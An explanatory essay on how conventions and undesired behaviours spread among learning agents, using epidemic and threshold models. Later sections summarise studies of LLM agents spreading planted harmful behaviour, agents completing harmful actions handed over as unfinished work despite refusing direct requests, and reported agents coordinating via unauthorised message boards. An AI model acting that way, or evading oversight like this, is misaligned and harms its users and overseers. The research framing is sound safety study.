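# How conventions and undesired behaviours spread through populations of learning agents

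## What spreads, and how agents learn it

A behaviour can spread through a whole population of learning agents even when each agent interacts with only a few others. The agents may be people, robots or computer programs, and they learn in the sense that experience changes what they do. Economists, linguists, epidemiologists and AI researchers have modelled this process. The behaviours they study range from harmless conventions, such as a shared word, to behaviours that nobody in charge wants, such as cheating on a test.

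*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, by Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, studies the Naming Game, in which a population of agents, say a thousand, needs a name for one object. Two agents meet at random, and one says a word from its own list, or makes one up if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both delete every other word from their lists. Otherwise, the listener adds it. Then another random pair meets. Each agent sees only its own list and doesn't know which word is most common, but after enough meetings all thousand use the same word. The researchers deliberately kept the rules simple to find out how little processing agents need to agree.

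Suppose the thousand agents are given a test instead of an object to name. Each agent remembers only its own tests and partners, and one happens to find that an empty answer file gets full marks. Some time later, all thousand may be handing in empty files. From outside, this population looks like the one that settled on a word, since in both every agent does the same thing. But the empty file benefits even the first agent to try it, whereas an agent gains nothing by using a word that no other agent knows.

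The population is all the agents a behaviour could spread among. The contact network records which agents can interact with or see which others. For disease, the textbook *Networks, Crowds, and Markets* represents each person as a node and links two people with an edge if they come into contact in a way that could transmit the infection. Which contacts count as edges therefore depends on what is spreading. Influence can run both ways between agents that exchange messages, but only from writer to reader when one agent reads another's finished work. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, draw an edge from one agent to another when the second influences the first, and usually assume that the influence runs both ways. In the Naming Game any agent can meet any other, so the network links every pair of agents, even though each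 agent has met only a few partners early on.

A seed is the first agent, or group of agents, to show a behaviour. The empty-file story has one seed, while the Naming Game has hundreds, because every agent that invents a word is that word's seed. All but one of the words in the Naming Game die out.

### Conventions, norms and undesired behaviour

A convention is a regular way of acting, such as driving on the right, that each agent prefers to follow as long as enough others follow it. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his 1969 account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists his conditions, which concern a situation that keeps recurring in some group. Everyone conforms to the regularity, expects everyone else to conform, and has roughly the same preferences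 about the possible outcomes. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do. Everyone would also prefer general conformity to some other, incompatible regularity if at least all but one followed that one instead. This last condition makes conventions arbitrary, since the group could have settled on driving on the left. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows these conditions hold, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

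An agent with a word list satisfies very little of that, since it has no expectations about others, let alone knowledge of what they know. Lewis's account has met related objections even for human beings. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that they still speak it by convention, because their language is arbitrary whether or not they realise it. That reading suits software much better. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simplify the notion further, treating a convention as a state with two values that spreads through local reinforcement. To "prefer" an action then means only that an agent's payoffs, or its rule for updating, favour the action when enough of its contacts take it. "Enough" also has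 to replace Lewis's "all but one", since a convention that is still spreading has not yet reached nearly everyone.

Ye and Zino distinguish norms in the stricter sense by their enforcement, since a group often backs a norm with actual or potential punishment for deviants. The economist Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, uses "norm" for both kinds of behaviour but draws the same distinction between mechanisms. Where people only want to coordinate, nobody has to punish deviants, because they already lose out by failing to coordinate. Where a norm runs against a person's immediate interest, as duelling did, it survives through disapproval, ostracism or loss of status. Drivers would mostly keep to their side of the road even without traffic fines, but people would have little reason to fight a duel if refusing brought no disgrace.

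Philosophers disagree about whether a convention can exist without being a norm. Margaret Gilbert objected that Lewis had left out the "should" in conventions, since people reproach those who break them. Lewis had anticipated the point and argued that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against everybody's preferences, including their own, and others will notice. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because rational agents could in theory keep a Lewisian convention without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. This criticism has some force for human society, but artificial agents usually do keep conventions in this way. Players of the Naming Game, for example, agree on a word although they have no means of reproaching anyone. Among people, the mechanisms often mix. Foot binding in China improved a daughter's marriage prospects, which is a coordination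 motive, and also signalled the family's status.

Undesired behaviour is behaviour that the agents' designers or users do not want, such as cheating on a test or defecting on a partner. Calling a behaviour undesired does not indicate how it spreads. It may be a convention, as when two agents both skip a safety check because a partner that insists on the check holds up the pair. It may also benefit an agent whatever other agents do, like the empty file. The difference affects how to get rid of the behaviour. If agents benefit only when others do the same, changing enough agents' behaviour gives the rest a reason to change too. If an agent benefits regardless, reforming all its neighbours does not reduce its reward for the behaviour.

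### How an agent comes to change

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on convention sorts models of learning partly by whether players can learn the results of interactions they took no part in. This determines how a behaviour can spread.

In own-experience learning, an agent learns only from its own interactions and the payoffs it received, without seeing how others interact with each other. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, a large population of independent learners plays simple games in random pairs. After each meeting, each player uses a learning rule to update its own policy, which is its set of probabilities of choosing each action. An agent learns about the rest of the population only through its partners, and it treats each one as a representative sample. A behaviour can still spread this way. When one agent changes what it does, it changes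 its next partner's payoff. That partner then adjusts its policy, which changes the payoffs of the agents it meets afterwards.

Agents can learn from more than the payoff of a meeting. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026), neural networks trained in populations play a game in which a speaker utters a symbol for one object in a scene and a listener has to point to that object. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The speaker raises the probability of the symbol it used after a success and changes nothing after a failure. The listener finds out which object was meant and corrects its reading of the symbol. It also shifts, with a fifth of the weight, towards uttering that symbol itself in the same situation. This last adjustment is imitation, but it still counts as own-experience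 learning because the listener took part in the meeting.

Observational learning is learning from the actions, work or results of other agents, including agents the learner has never dealt with. *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (2020) models an extreme case. In each round, new players draw a sample from a common history of past play, with more weight on recent rounds, then choose their actions and add their own round to the history. Any one individual hardly ever plays, so nearly everything it knows comes from other players' games. In work on norms, Young assumes that people know both their own past and a sample of what has happened to others in their group.

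Observers also differ in what they need to see. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, distinguishes people who adopt on contact with an adopter, people who adopt when enough of the group has done so, and people who wait for evidence from earlier adopters that the innovation is worth having, however popular it is. Unlike an agent that learns only from its own payoffs, an observer of any kind can pick up a behaviour it has never tried. A visible success can also reach many observers at once, rather than only the next partner, as a private success does.

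Language models can also change their behaviour in context. Their weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed in ordinary use, but their output also depends on the text they are given, which can include a record of what has happened so far. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) uses this in a close relative of the Naming Game, in which 24 agents in random pairs choose among ten names. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and this history changes during the game while the model's weights stay fixed.

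In-context change is defined by where the change is stored, so an agent can learn this way from its own experience or from observing others. An agent whose history holds only its own meetings is an own-experience learner, and one whose history includes a teammate's finished work is an observer. Deleting the history removes an in-context habit, whereas a habit trained into the weights remains when the agent starts again with an empty history. A short memory has a similar effect to deletion, since an agent that remembers only its last five meetings cannot be kept to a convention by earlier ones.

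### Three patterns of growth

An adoption curve plots the share of a population that shows a behaviour against time. People use "spread" for at least three different ways that curve can rise.

Early growth is exponential if each adopter produces further adopters at a constant rate while almost everyone is still available to be converted. If p is the share of adopters and λ the rate at which contact with adopters converts the others, the simplest model is dp/dt = λp(1 − p). While p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and p doubles at regular intervals. Growth later slows because more contacts are with agents that have already adopted, and the curve flattens into an S. Starting from one adopter in a thousand, ten doublings would reach everybody if every contact were with an agent that had not yet adopted. Whether growth of this kind starts at all depends on the reproduction number, the average number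 of further adopters that one early adopter produces. The S shape depends on contact between agents. If agents discover the behaviour independently, each at its own constant rate, the curve is steepest at the start and flattens from there; Young's diffusion paper contains a short proof that this holds however much the agents differ.

Spread along a steadily advancing front looks different. Suppose the thousand agents stand in a ring and in each round every adopter converts its immediate neighbours. Only the two ends of the converted stretch can grow, so each round adds two adopters, and the last agent changes after about 500 rounds. On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, the converted patch widens at constant speed and the number of adopters grows roughly with the square of time, reaching 221 after ten rounds. Marvel, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *The small-world effect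 is a modern phenomenon*, use the example of the Black Death, which reached France in 1348, Germany in 1349 and Scandinavia in 1350, moving at about 800 kilometres a year. They prove that, in their model, such a front can hold a constant speed only if the chance of contact between two individuals falls off exponentially or faster with the distance between them. If long-distance contacts are more common than that, new centres appear far ahead of the front. *Random Spatial Networks* (2017) describes an intermediate case, "hop-and-spread", in which the behaviour moves as a local wave until it happens to cross a long link and starts a second wave elsewhere. Among software agents, distance means the number of steps between two agents in the contact network, regardless of where the machines are.

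In the third pattern, which the Naming Game follows, very little seems to happen for a long time, and then nearly everything changes at once. At first the agents mostly invent words and fill up their lists. Then their lists slowly begin to overlap, and the share of successful meetings rises as about 3t/N², where t is the number of meetings so far and N is the number of agents. With a thousand agents, the success rate is about 3% after ten thousand meetings. Agreement then comes suddenly, and the larger the population, the shorter this transition is relative to the wait before it.

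An established convention can produce the same pattern for another reason. An agent that deviates alone does worse, so deviations die out until enough of them coincide, by chance or because of outside pressure. Foot binding persisted for centuries and then disappeared almost entirely within a generation. According to *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008), the time a population takes to settle on a new choice can, on some networks, grow exponentially with the number of agents, so large populations can change extremely slowly.

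On ordinary axes, the first pattern is easy to confuse with the third because exponential growth also looks flat at first. After five doublings, one seed in a population of 1,000 has become 32 adopters, which are barely visible on a plot of the whole population. On a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line from the beginning, whereas a wait shows no steady climb until the change happens. The growth curve for a front on a grid is straight only when both axes are logarithmic.

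A behaviour stalls when its adoption curve levels off before it has reached most of the population. A tipping point is the level of adoption a behaviour must pass to keep spreading without further help. If it stays below that level, adoption falls back.

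## Spread from a single contact

The simplest growth equation, dp/dt = λp(1 − p), assumes that an agent that adopts a behaviour keeps it for ever. Most learners can lose a behaviour, since they may find something that works better, be corrected by a supervisor, or forget the meeting in which they picked it up. Epidemiologists represent both adoption and loss in the susceptible–infected–susceptible (SIS) model, which they use for diseases that leave no immunity. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) reviews this family of models and its extension to information, cultural norms and social behaviour.

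The model describes simple contagion, in which one contact with an adopter can be enough. Let I be the share of agents that show the behaviour at a given moment, and suppose that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. An adopter passes the behaviour on at rate b, which is the number of conversions it would make per round if nobody it met had adopted yet. Only a share 1 − I of the agents it meets are still available, so adopters as a group add bI(1 − I) to the adopting share per round. Meanwhile each adopter drops the behaviour at rate g, which takes away gI. The difference between gains and losses is the growth:

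dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − gI

### Growth, levelling off and dying out

While adopters are rare, the equation simplifies to dI/dt = (b − g)I, so the share of adopters grows exponentially at rate b − g if b is larger than g. An adopter keeps the behaviour for 1/g rounds on average and converts b others per round, so it produces an average of b/g further adopters before it stops. The share grows only if this reproduction number is above 1, which is the same condition as b > g.

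The share stops growing when gains equal losses, which happens when b(1 − I) = g. It therefore settles at I = 1 − g/b.

With b = 0.5 and g = 0.2, an adopter keeps the behaviour for five rounds on average and converts one agent every two rounds, so the reproduction number is 2.5. The number of adopters initially grows at a rate of 0.3 per round, doubling about every 2.3 rounds, and the resting level is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 60%. With one seed in a population of a thousand, the equation predicts that adoption will reach half of that level after about 21 rounds. With one seed in a million, it takes about 44 rounds, so a population a thousand times larger adds only about 23 rounds.

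The agents that make up the 60% keep changing. In every round, 12% of the population drops the behaviour and another 12% takes it up, so individual agents switch back and forth while the total hardly moves. In the Naming Game, by contrast, all agents end up with the same word and keep it. A behaviour can also spread exponentially at first and still stall. If its reproduction number is between 1 and 2, it levels off at less than half the population.

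If g rises to 0.6 and b stays the same, the reproduction number falls to 0.83, the number of adopters halves about every seven rounds, and the behaviour dies out. It dies out even if 90% of the agents show it at the outset, because losses exceed gains at every level. The SIS model therefore has no tipping point. For given rates, the long-run level is the same whether one agent or half the population starts with the behaviour. This makes it a poor model of a convention, whose survival depends on how many agents already follow it, and a better model of a behaviour like the empty answer file, which benefits an agent whatever the others do.

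In one variant, agents that drop the behaviour never take it up again, for instance because someone has corrected them permanently. The early growth and the threshold stay the same, but the adopters eventually run out of agents to convert and the level of adoption falls to zero.

This all assumes that contact with an adopter can change an agent. For agents that learn only from their own experience, whether that happens depends on the behaviour. A partner that defects changes the payoff of the agent it meets, so one contact can set off retaliation even if the agent never sees anyone else's games. A private cheat doesn't change other agents' payoffs, so an agent that learns only from its own test scores learns nothing from meeting a colleague that hands in empty files. In that case b is zero, each agent has to discover the flaw for itself, and adoption follows the curve for independent discovery.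 Once agents can read each other's work or messages, b rises above zero and exponential growth becomes possible.

### Why a seed can fail above the threshold

The equation treats the number of adopters as continuous, but a seed is a single agent, and it may drop the behaviour before passing it on. Mathematicians work out how often this happens with a branching process, which follows the adopters like a family tree. It assumes that adopters are still too few for their lines of descent to interfere with each other.

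Breban and Schneider (2024), in *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, set up the calculation by asking what happens to the seed first. Let p be the chance that its line dies out. With b = 0.5 and g = 0.2, the first event is a conversion with probability 0.5/0.7, or 5/7, and a dropping with probability 2/7. If the seed drops the behaviour, the line is finished. If it converts someone, there are two adopters, and both of their lines must die out, which happens with probability p². So

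p = (5/7)p² + 2/7

This equation has the solutions 1 and 0.4, and above the threshold the smaller one applies. The seed therefore fails with probability 0.4, which is 1 divided by the reproduction number of 2.5. In general, a seed fails with probability g/b if b is larger than g, and with certainty otherwise, a rule that Breban and Schneider credit to the statistician Kendall. In this example, about 29% of seeds (2/7) convert nobody, and about 11% start short chains that die out.

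The chance that a behaviour spreads rises quickly with the number of seeds. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, give the probability that all seeds fail as 1/R raised to the power of the number of seeds, where R is the reproduction number. When R is 2.5, this probability is 0.064 for three seeds and 0.01 for five. An experimenter learns little from planting a behaviour once and seeing it vanish, because a behaviour with an R of 2.5 would vanish in two trials out of five. Five failures in a row would be strong evidence against an R that high.

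Averages over many runs can mislead for the same reason. Thompson and colleagues computed outbreak sizes for a population of 1,000 in which infection gives lasting immunity and the reproduction number is 2. Virtually every outbreak reached either at most 20 individuals or between 700 and 860, so hardly any were close to the average size.

For a given reproduction number, a behaviour that starts with a single adopter is more likely to die out the more adopters differ in how long they keep it. The 40% chance of failure applies when adopters drop the behaviour at a constant rate, so that some drop it almost at once and others keep it for a long time. If every adopter kept it for exactly five rounds, the number of further adopters each one produced would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent chance events. For that case, Breban and Schneider give the equation p = exp(−R(1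 − p)) for the chance of failure p, which is only about 11% when R = 2.5. The average adopter produces 2.5 further adopters in both cases.

In any finite population, chance also eventually eliminates the behaviour, as Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out. All adopters happen to drop it at about the same time, and nobody is left to pass it on. But well above the threshold and in a large population, this can take so long that it has no practical importance.

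### Uneven numbers of contacts

So far every agent has met the others equally often. Suppose instead that each agent has a fixed number of contacts, k, and let r be the rate at which an adopter passes the behaviour to a given contact, divided by the rate at which adopters drop it. If everybody has ten contacts, the reproduction number is 10r, and the behaviour spreads when r is above 0.1.

If 90% of the agents have five contacts each and the other 10% have fifty-five, the average is still ten. But an agent with fifty-five contacts is eleven times as exposed as one with five, and once it has adopted the behaviour, it has eleven times as many others to convert. The threshold depends on the square of k because an agent's number of contacts affects both its exposure and how many others it can convert. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues derive the threshold as the mean of k divided by the mean of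 k², for networks in which well-connected agents have no special tendency to link to each other. In this example the mean of k² is 325, so the threshold falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. At r = 0.05 the behaviour dies out among agents with ten contacts each (reproduction number 0.5) but spreads in the uneven population (about 1.6).

Real contact data show the same effect. *Data-driven contact structures* (2020) compares several descriptions of who meets whom in Italy, all with the same average number of contacts. The threshold falls as the descriptions include more of the unevenness in contacts. For software agents, the equivalent of a person with many contacts might be a coordinator whose messages every other agent reads.

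The resting level can be low even when the threshold is low. In some very uneven networks the threshold approaches zero as the network grows, so almost any behaviour can persist. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that the resting level then rises very slowly with r. The behaviour may survive mostly around the best-connected agents.

The assumption of random mixing also fails when agents meet only their neighbours. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) simulated crowds in which a language model determines how each agent feels and reacts, based on what that agent sees and hears nearby. In one scenario, 26 agents stood along an 80-metre lane, and four at one end were panicking. Alarm moved down the lane at roughly one metre per second. It reached 97% of the agents within 12 metres of the initial four but only 15% of those in the farthest stretch.

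### How many agents must resist

If a share v of the agents can't adopt the behaviour, that share of an early adopter's contacts has no effect. The behaviour's reproduction number falls from b/g to (1 − v)b/g, and growth stops when this drops below 1. The share that must resist is therefore 1 − g/b, or 1 minus 1 over the original reproduction number, which is 60% in the example. Epidemiologists call this share the herd immunity threshold, and *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* lists it as 67% for a reproduction number of 3, 75% for 4 and 90% for 10.

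The answer equals the resting level because resistant agents block the same share of contacts as adopters do at that level, but without showing the behaviour. At the resting level, 60% of an adopter's contacts have already adopted, so each adopter replaces itself exactly once.

The share of agents that need training also depends on how well the training works. If it makes an agent refuse the behaviour in only 80% of the contacts that would otherwise have converted it, then 75% of the population needs the training, since 0.6/0.8 is 0.75. If it works only half the time, the required share is 120%, so training alone can't stop the spread even if every agent receives it. Designers would also have to cut contacts or shorten the time an agent keeps the behaviour. In the example, either change would be enough on its own if b fell from 0.5 to below 0.2 or the average stay fell from five rounds to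 under two.

When some agents have many more contacts than others, it matters which ones are made resistant. In the population where agents have either five or fifty-five contacts and r = 0.05, about 38% of agents must be resistant to stop the spread if designers pick them at random. Making only the best-connected 10% resistant would also stop it, because the remaining agents have five contacts each and so a reproduction number of at most 0.25.

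### Simulations with language model agents

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, brought this equation to language model agents. They planted a harmful behaviour in simulated agents that chat in random pairs, and tracked how many came to show it. In each round half of the agents ask questions and half answer, and only a questioner can pass the behaviour on. If β is the chance that it does so and γ the chance that an adopter drops the behaviour in a given round, the share c of carriers follows

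dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

This is the SIS equation with b = β/2, since a carrier asks the questions only half the time. The behaviour spreads if β is larger than 2γ, and the share of agents carrying it settles at 1 − 2γ/β. The time to reach a given share grows with the logarithm of the population, so at the highest possible rate (β = 1, γ = 0) a billion agents take about 14 rounds longer than a million.

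In runs with 256 agents and one seed, 90% of the agents had shown the behaviour by about round 17. The paper's best-known result is a simulation of a million agents, nearly all of which showed it before round 32. One caption describes a single seed in that run, but according to the text, the researchers seeded 1,024 agents to save computation. By the paper's equation, a single seed would have needed about 14 more rounds even at the highest rate, which is still fast, and the logarithmic growth holds. However, the million-agent run does not test whether a single seed survives, because with 1,024 seeds the chance that they all fail is practically nil.

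Later work has kept the equation and looked for ways to stop the behaviour from persisting. *Cowpox* (2025) tries to make agents immune. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) starts from the same condition, that the behaviour persists if agents pick it up more than twice as readily as they lose it, and also examines cures that pass from agent to agent. Such a cure succeeds only if it converts adopters faster than adopters convert untouched agents and faster than they reconvert cured ones.

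*AgentWorm* (2026) projects that a harmful behaviour would level off at about 95% of agents in an ecosystem of 40,000, even if all of them ran on the most resistant model tested. The researchers measured how often transmission attempts succeed, but they assumed that each agent has five contacts per cycle and that operators clean up 5% of affected agents per cycle. The 95% figure depends on those assumptions, and nobody has observed such an outbreak.

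*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traces how a planted behaviour passes from one assistant to the next in simulated workplaces and households. The assistants are linked only by the documents their users exchange. In the larger simulations, the behaviour still reached 60–80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight steps. A chain ended when an assistant failed to store the behaviour in its memory or to reproduce it in a later document.

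The behaviour in these simulations was designed to spread, but Durupinar's crowds allow a test without such a design. In 20 runs of an evacuation, each with 24 agents, one of them alarmed at the start, the alarmed share rose from 5% to a peak of 47% within 20 seconds and later settled around 22%. The SIS equation fitted this curve better than the variant with lasting immunity. The reproduction number was above 1 in 19 of the 20 runs, with a median of 1.4. Durupinar also tried a version in which alarm spreads disproportionately faster once many agents are alarmed, as it would if spread required a critical mass, but it fitted no better.

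With fixed rates, the SIS model can't produce a peak of 47% followed by a fall to 22%, because a share that starts low climbs to its resting level and stays there. The fall came as the crowd reached a safe area, which presumably changed the rates. The late level also varied from 0 to 76% between runs. In a shorter version of the evacuation, the effect of alarmed neighbours on an agent's next reaction disappeared once Durupinar compared moments within the same run, so the shared emergency may have caused part of the rise. The result supports simple contagion as a rough description of alarm in small crowds, but it doesn't establish a reproduction number that would apply to other agents or behaviours.

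### First deviation, transmission and recovery

The SIS equation doesn't explain where the first adopter of a behaviour comes from, and for most undesired behaviours nobody plants one. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adds a way for the first adopter to arise. The researchers, at the Chinese technology company Tencent's Zhuque Lab, were responding to reports that OpenAI agents working on separate tasks had coordinated through unauthorised message boards. They divide such an event into three processes: accidental mutation, in which an agent deviates without an example to follow; contagion, in which other agents receive the unsafe plan and act on it; and recovery, in which an agent corrects itself or an operator isolates or resets it. The unit is a session, a single run of an agent with its own context, and the model's weights never change.

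The chance that a deviation occurs is easy to confuse with how far it spreads. If each of M independent decisions has a small chance q of producing a first deviation, at least one occurs with probability 1 − (1 − q)^M. With a chance of one in 10,000 and 10,000 decisions, that is about 63%, so first deviations are likely in a large deployment even when the models are well-behaved. But q doesn't affect how far the behaviour then spreads, which depends on contact, adoption and recovery, so making first deviations ten times rarer doesn't change the reproduction number.

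For a population that runs on a single model, Wu and colleagues write the reproduction number as the number of other sessions that an affected session reaches before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the behaviour. For copied code, a propagation factor plays the same role. When the reproduction number is below 1, chains of spread stay finite but may still be harmful. At 0.8, one seed leads to an average of five affected sessions, including itself.

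Mixed populations need more than one number, because a model may be less likely to adopt a behaviour from copies of itself than from another model. Wu and colleagues use the next-generation matrix, a table from epidemiology that lists how many new adopters of each type one adopter of each type produces. Suppose half the agents run on model A and half on model B. An affected A session leads to 0.2 more affected A sessions and 1.6 affected B sessions, and an affected B session leads to 0.9 affected A sessions and 0.2 more affected B sessions. The reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which adopters multiply per generation once the mix of types has settled. Here it is 0.2 + √(1.6 × 0.9), or 1.4. In a population of only A or only B, each agent would have twice as many contacts with copies of its own model, but the number would still be only 0.4, too low for the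 behaviour to keep spreading. Developers who tested each model only among copies of itself would therefore miss the problem.

To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues built 20 test scenarios, among them a software release, a customer refund and the handling of medical data. Each offers the agent one harmful action and one safe way to finish. The agent faced every scenario three times: as a normal task, as a direct request to do harm, and as unfinished work in which a predecessor had already prepared the harmful action. In the third case the only new instruction was to continue. A modified model with weakened refusals had written the predecessor's part. A protected log recorded what the agent actually did, whatever it said. Four models ran under the main version of the test, with these rates of harm:

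| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm occurred in 0–5% of normal runs and in 40–95% of runs after exposure. Both GLM models refused most direct requests (middle column) but carried out the same harmful action far more often when it was presented as work in progress. Qwen complied with nearly everything, so the two conditions differed in only one scenario.

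When the researchers cut the predecessor's work short, glm-5.3-flash did harm only if a complete prepared action remained. It did harm in 6 of those 22 runs, and in none of the 38 where the work broke off in ordinary text or reasoning. The DeepSeek model did no harm in any shortened run, but this doesn't show that it recovered, because it timed out or left the matter unresolved every time instead of completing the task safely.

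These results measure only one step in the spread, under artificial conditions. Twenty normal runs are too few to estimate how often first deviations arise, since a model that showed no harm in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 13.9% at 95% confidence. The exposures came from a single modified model, and messages that agents naturally send each other may be more or less persuasive. The test ended with the recipient's action, so it did not measure whether the recipient would have passed the plan on. Wu and colleagues showed separately that two supposedly isolated test environments could exchange data under the default settings of a common agent tool, but no language model took part in that check, and the researchers supplied the address.

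The rates of contact and recovery have not been measured, so the reproduction number is unknown. If the 40% and 95% were true adoption rates, then for the behaviour to keep spreading, an affected session would have to reach more than 2.5 or 1.05 others, respectively, before it recovered. Wu and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown an outbreak. They propose an experiment that would record which session read which message and what it did next.

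## Spread that needs several examples

In the SIS model, a single contact can convert an agent, and a second adopter gives it another chance of conversion. But many agents adopt a behaviour only after the third or fourth example. The number or share of others who must show a behaviour before an agent adopts it is called the agent's adoption threshold. For example, a worker who would never walk out alone may join a strike once half the workshop has stopped work. When agents have such thresholds, a behaviour can fail to spread even if nearly everyone would join in once enough others had.

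### One changed threshold

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the next person, and the riot grows this way until all 100 have joined.

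If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter. The person with threshold 0 still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

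Even the successful riot doesn't grow exponentially, since only one person joins at each step. In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) the share who have joined after step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Growth stops at the first level where F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold the riot has reached is already in it.

Granovetter also tried normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just above that value, the number jumps to nearly 100, although the mean threshold is still 25. The wider spread adds a few people with very low thresholds, and eventually enough of them riot to trigger the large group whose thresholds are near the mean.

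Unlike the SIS model, this one can have a tipping point. Suppose the thresholds have a standard deviation of 10 and people go home if the riot becomes too small for them. If an outside event draws in 10 people, the riot shrinks to about 7 and then to 3, because only about 7 people have thresholds of 10 or lower. If the event draws in 20, the riot grows to about 31 people, then 72, then practically everyone. The tipping point lies between 14 and 15 rioters.

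Chance also matters when crowds are small. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 form at random in a city where all thresholds from 0% to 99% are equally common. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. More than half of the crowds produce one rioter at most, while others from the same city can produce a large riot. Two groups of software agents drawn at random from the same population could differ just as much.

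This fragility depends partly on people obeying their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. For instance, in the crowd where nobody has a threshold of 1, the riot can continue if one of the people with threshold 2 joins early.

### Too few contacts or too many

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave each agent only a few randomly chosen contacts and had it adopt a behaviour once the share of them that had adopted reached its threshold. If one agent starts the behaviour in a large network, hardly any agent has two adopting contacts early on, so the behaviour can spread only through agents that will adopt after a single contact has. Watts calls these agents vulnerable. An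 agent with k contacts is vulnerable if its threshold is at most 1/k. With a threshold of 18%, agents with five or fewer contacts are vulnerable, since one contact in five is 20% but one in six is 17%.

For a cascade to reach a large part of the network, the vulnerable agents must form a connected cluster that itself makes up a substantial share of the network. Let p(k) be the share of agents with k contacts, v(k) the share of those that are vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. Watts's cascade condition is

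Σ k(k − 1) v(k) p(k) > z

Dividing both sides by z turns the left-hand side into a reproduction number, the average number of further adopters that each early adopter produces, which the condition requires to be greater than one. The probability that a link from an adopter leads to an agent with k contacts is kp(k)/z, because well-connected agents are at the end of more links. That agent adopts with probability v(k) and then has k − 1 other contacts that it could lead to adopt.

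If every threshold is 18% and links are random, the reproduction number is 0.79 when agents average 0.8 contacts, 1.9 when they average three, and 0.34 when they average eight. It exceeds 1 only when the average is between about 1 and 5.8. Below that range, the network consists of small separate fragments, so the behaviour cannot spread far. Above that range, most agents have so many contacts that a single adopter is too small a share of them to meet the threshold.

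In a simple contagion, extra contacts only help the behaviour spread. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out that simple contagion and threshold models both have a critical value of about 1 divided by the average number of contacts. A disease spreads if its transmission rate is above this value, but a cascade can happen only if the adoption threshold is below it.

Large cascades are rare near the dense end of the range, but enormous when they happen. In one set of 1,000 trials there, Watts saw a single large cascade, which covered the entire network, while the behaviour spread very little from the other seeds. Once the vulnerable cluster has adopted, other agents see several adopters at once, and the many links that blocked most seeds now carry the behaviour everywhere. Even hundreds of failed seeds therefore don't rule out a cascade through the whole population, whereas an experimenter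 can learn a lot about a simple contagion from a few failures.

Watts found that cascades are possible on more networks when agents' thresholds vary more, but on fewer when their numbers of contacts vary more. This second effect is the opposite of what happens in simple contagion. An agent that is vulnerable because it has few contacts can also tip few others. A well-connected seed is still more likely to succeed than an average one. If the vulnerable cluster contains 5% of the agents, a seed with five contacts has about a 23% chance of being connected to it, and a seed with fifty contacts has about a 92% chance.

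Dense networks hinder this kind of spread only if an agent's threshold is a share of its contacts rather than a fixed number. Each contact that hasn't adopted a behaviour makes an agent harder to convince if it waits for half its contacts, but not if it needs only two adopters. Centola and Macy (2007) stress this distinction in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, and it would also matter to designers of software agents. Adding agents to a shared channel could protect those that follow the majority from undesired behaviours, but it would expose those that accept anything two other agents confirm.

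### Clusters and long links

Centola and Macy call a contagion complex if an agent needs at least two different sources before it adopts. A cold with a 10% chance of transmission per meeting may take several meetings to pass on, but it isn't a complex contagion, because all the meetings can be with the same carrier. Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might wait for a second source. A behaviour may be worthwhile only if others join in, as in a coordination game. A surprising claim is more credible from several people, a controversial practice looks more legitimate when several people follow it, and emotions build up in gatherings.

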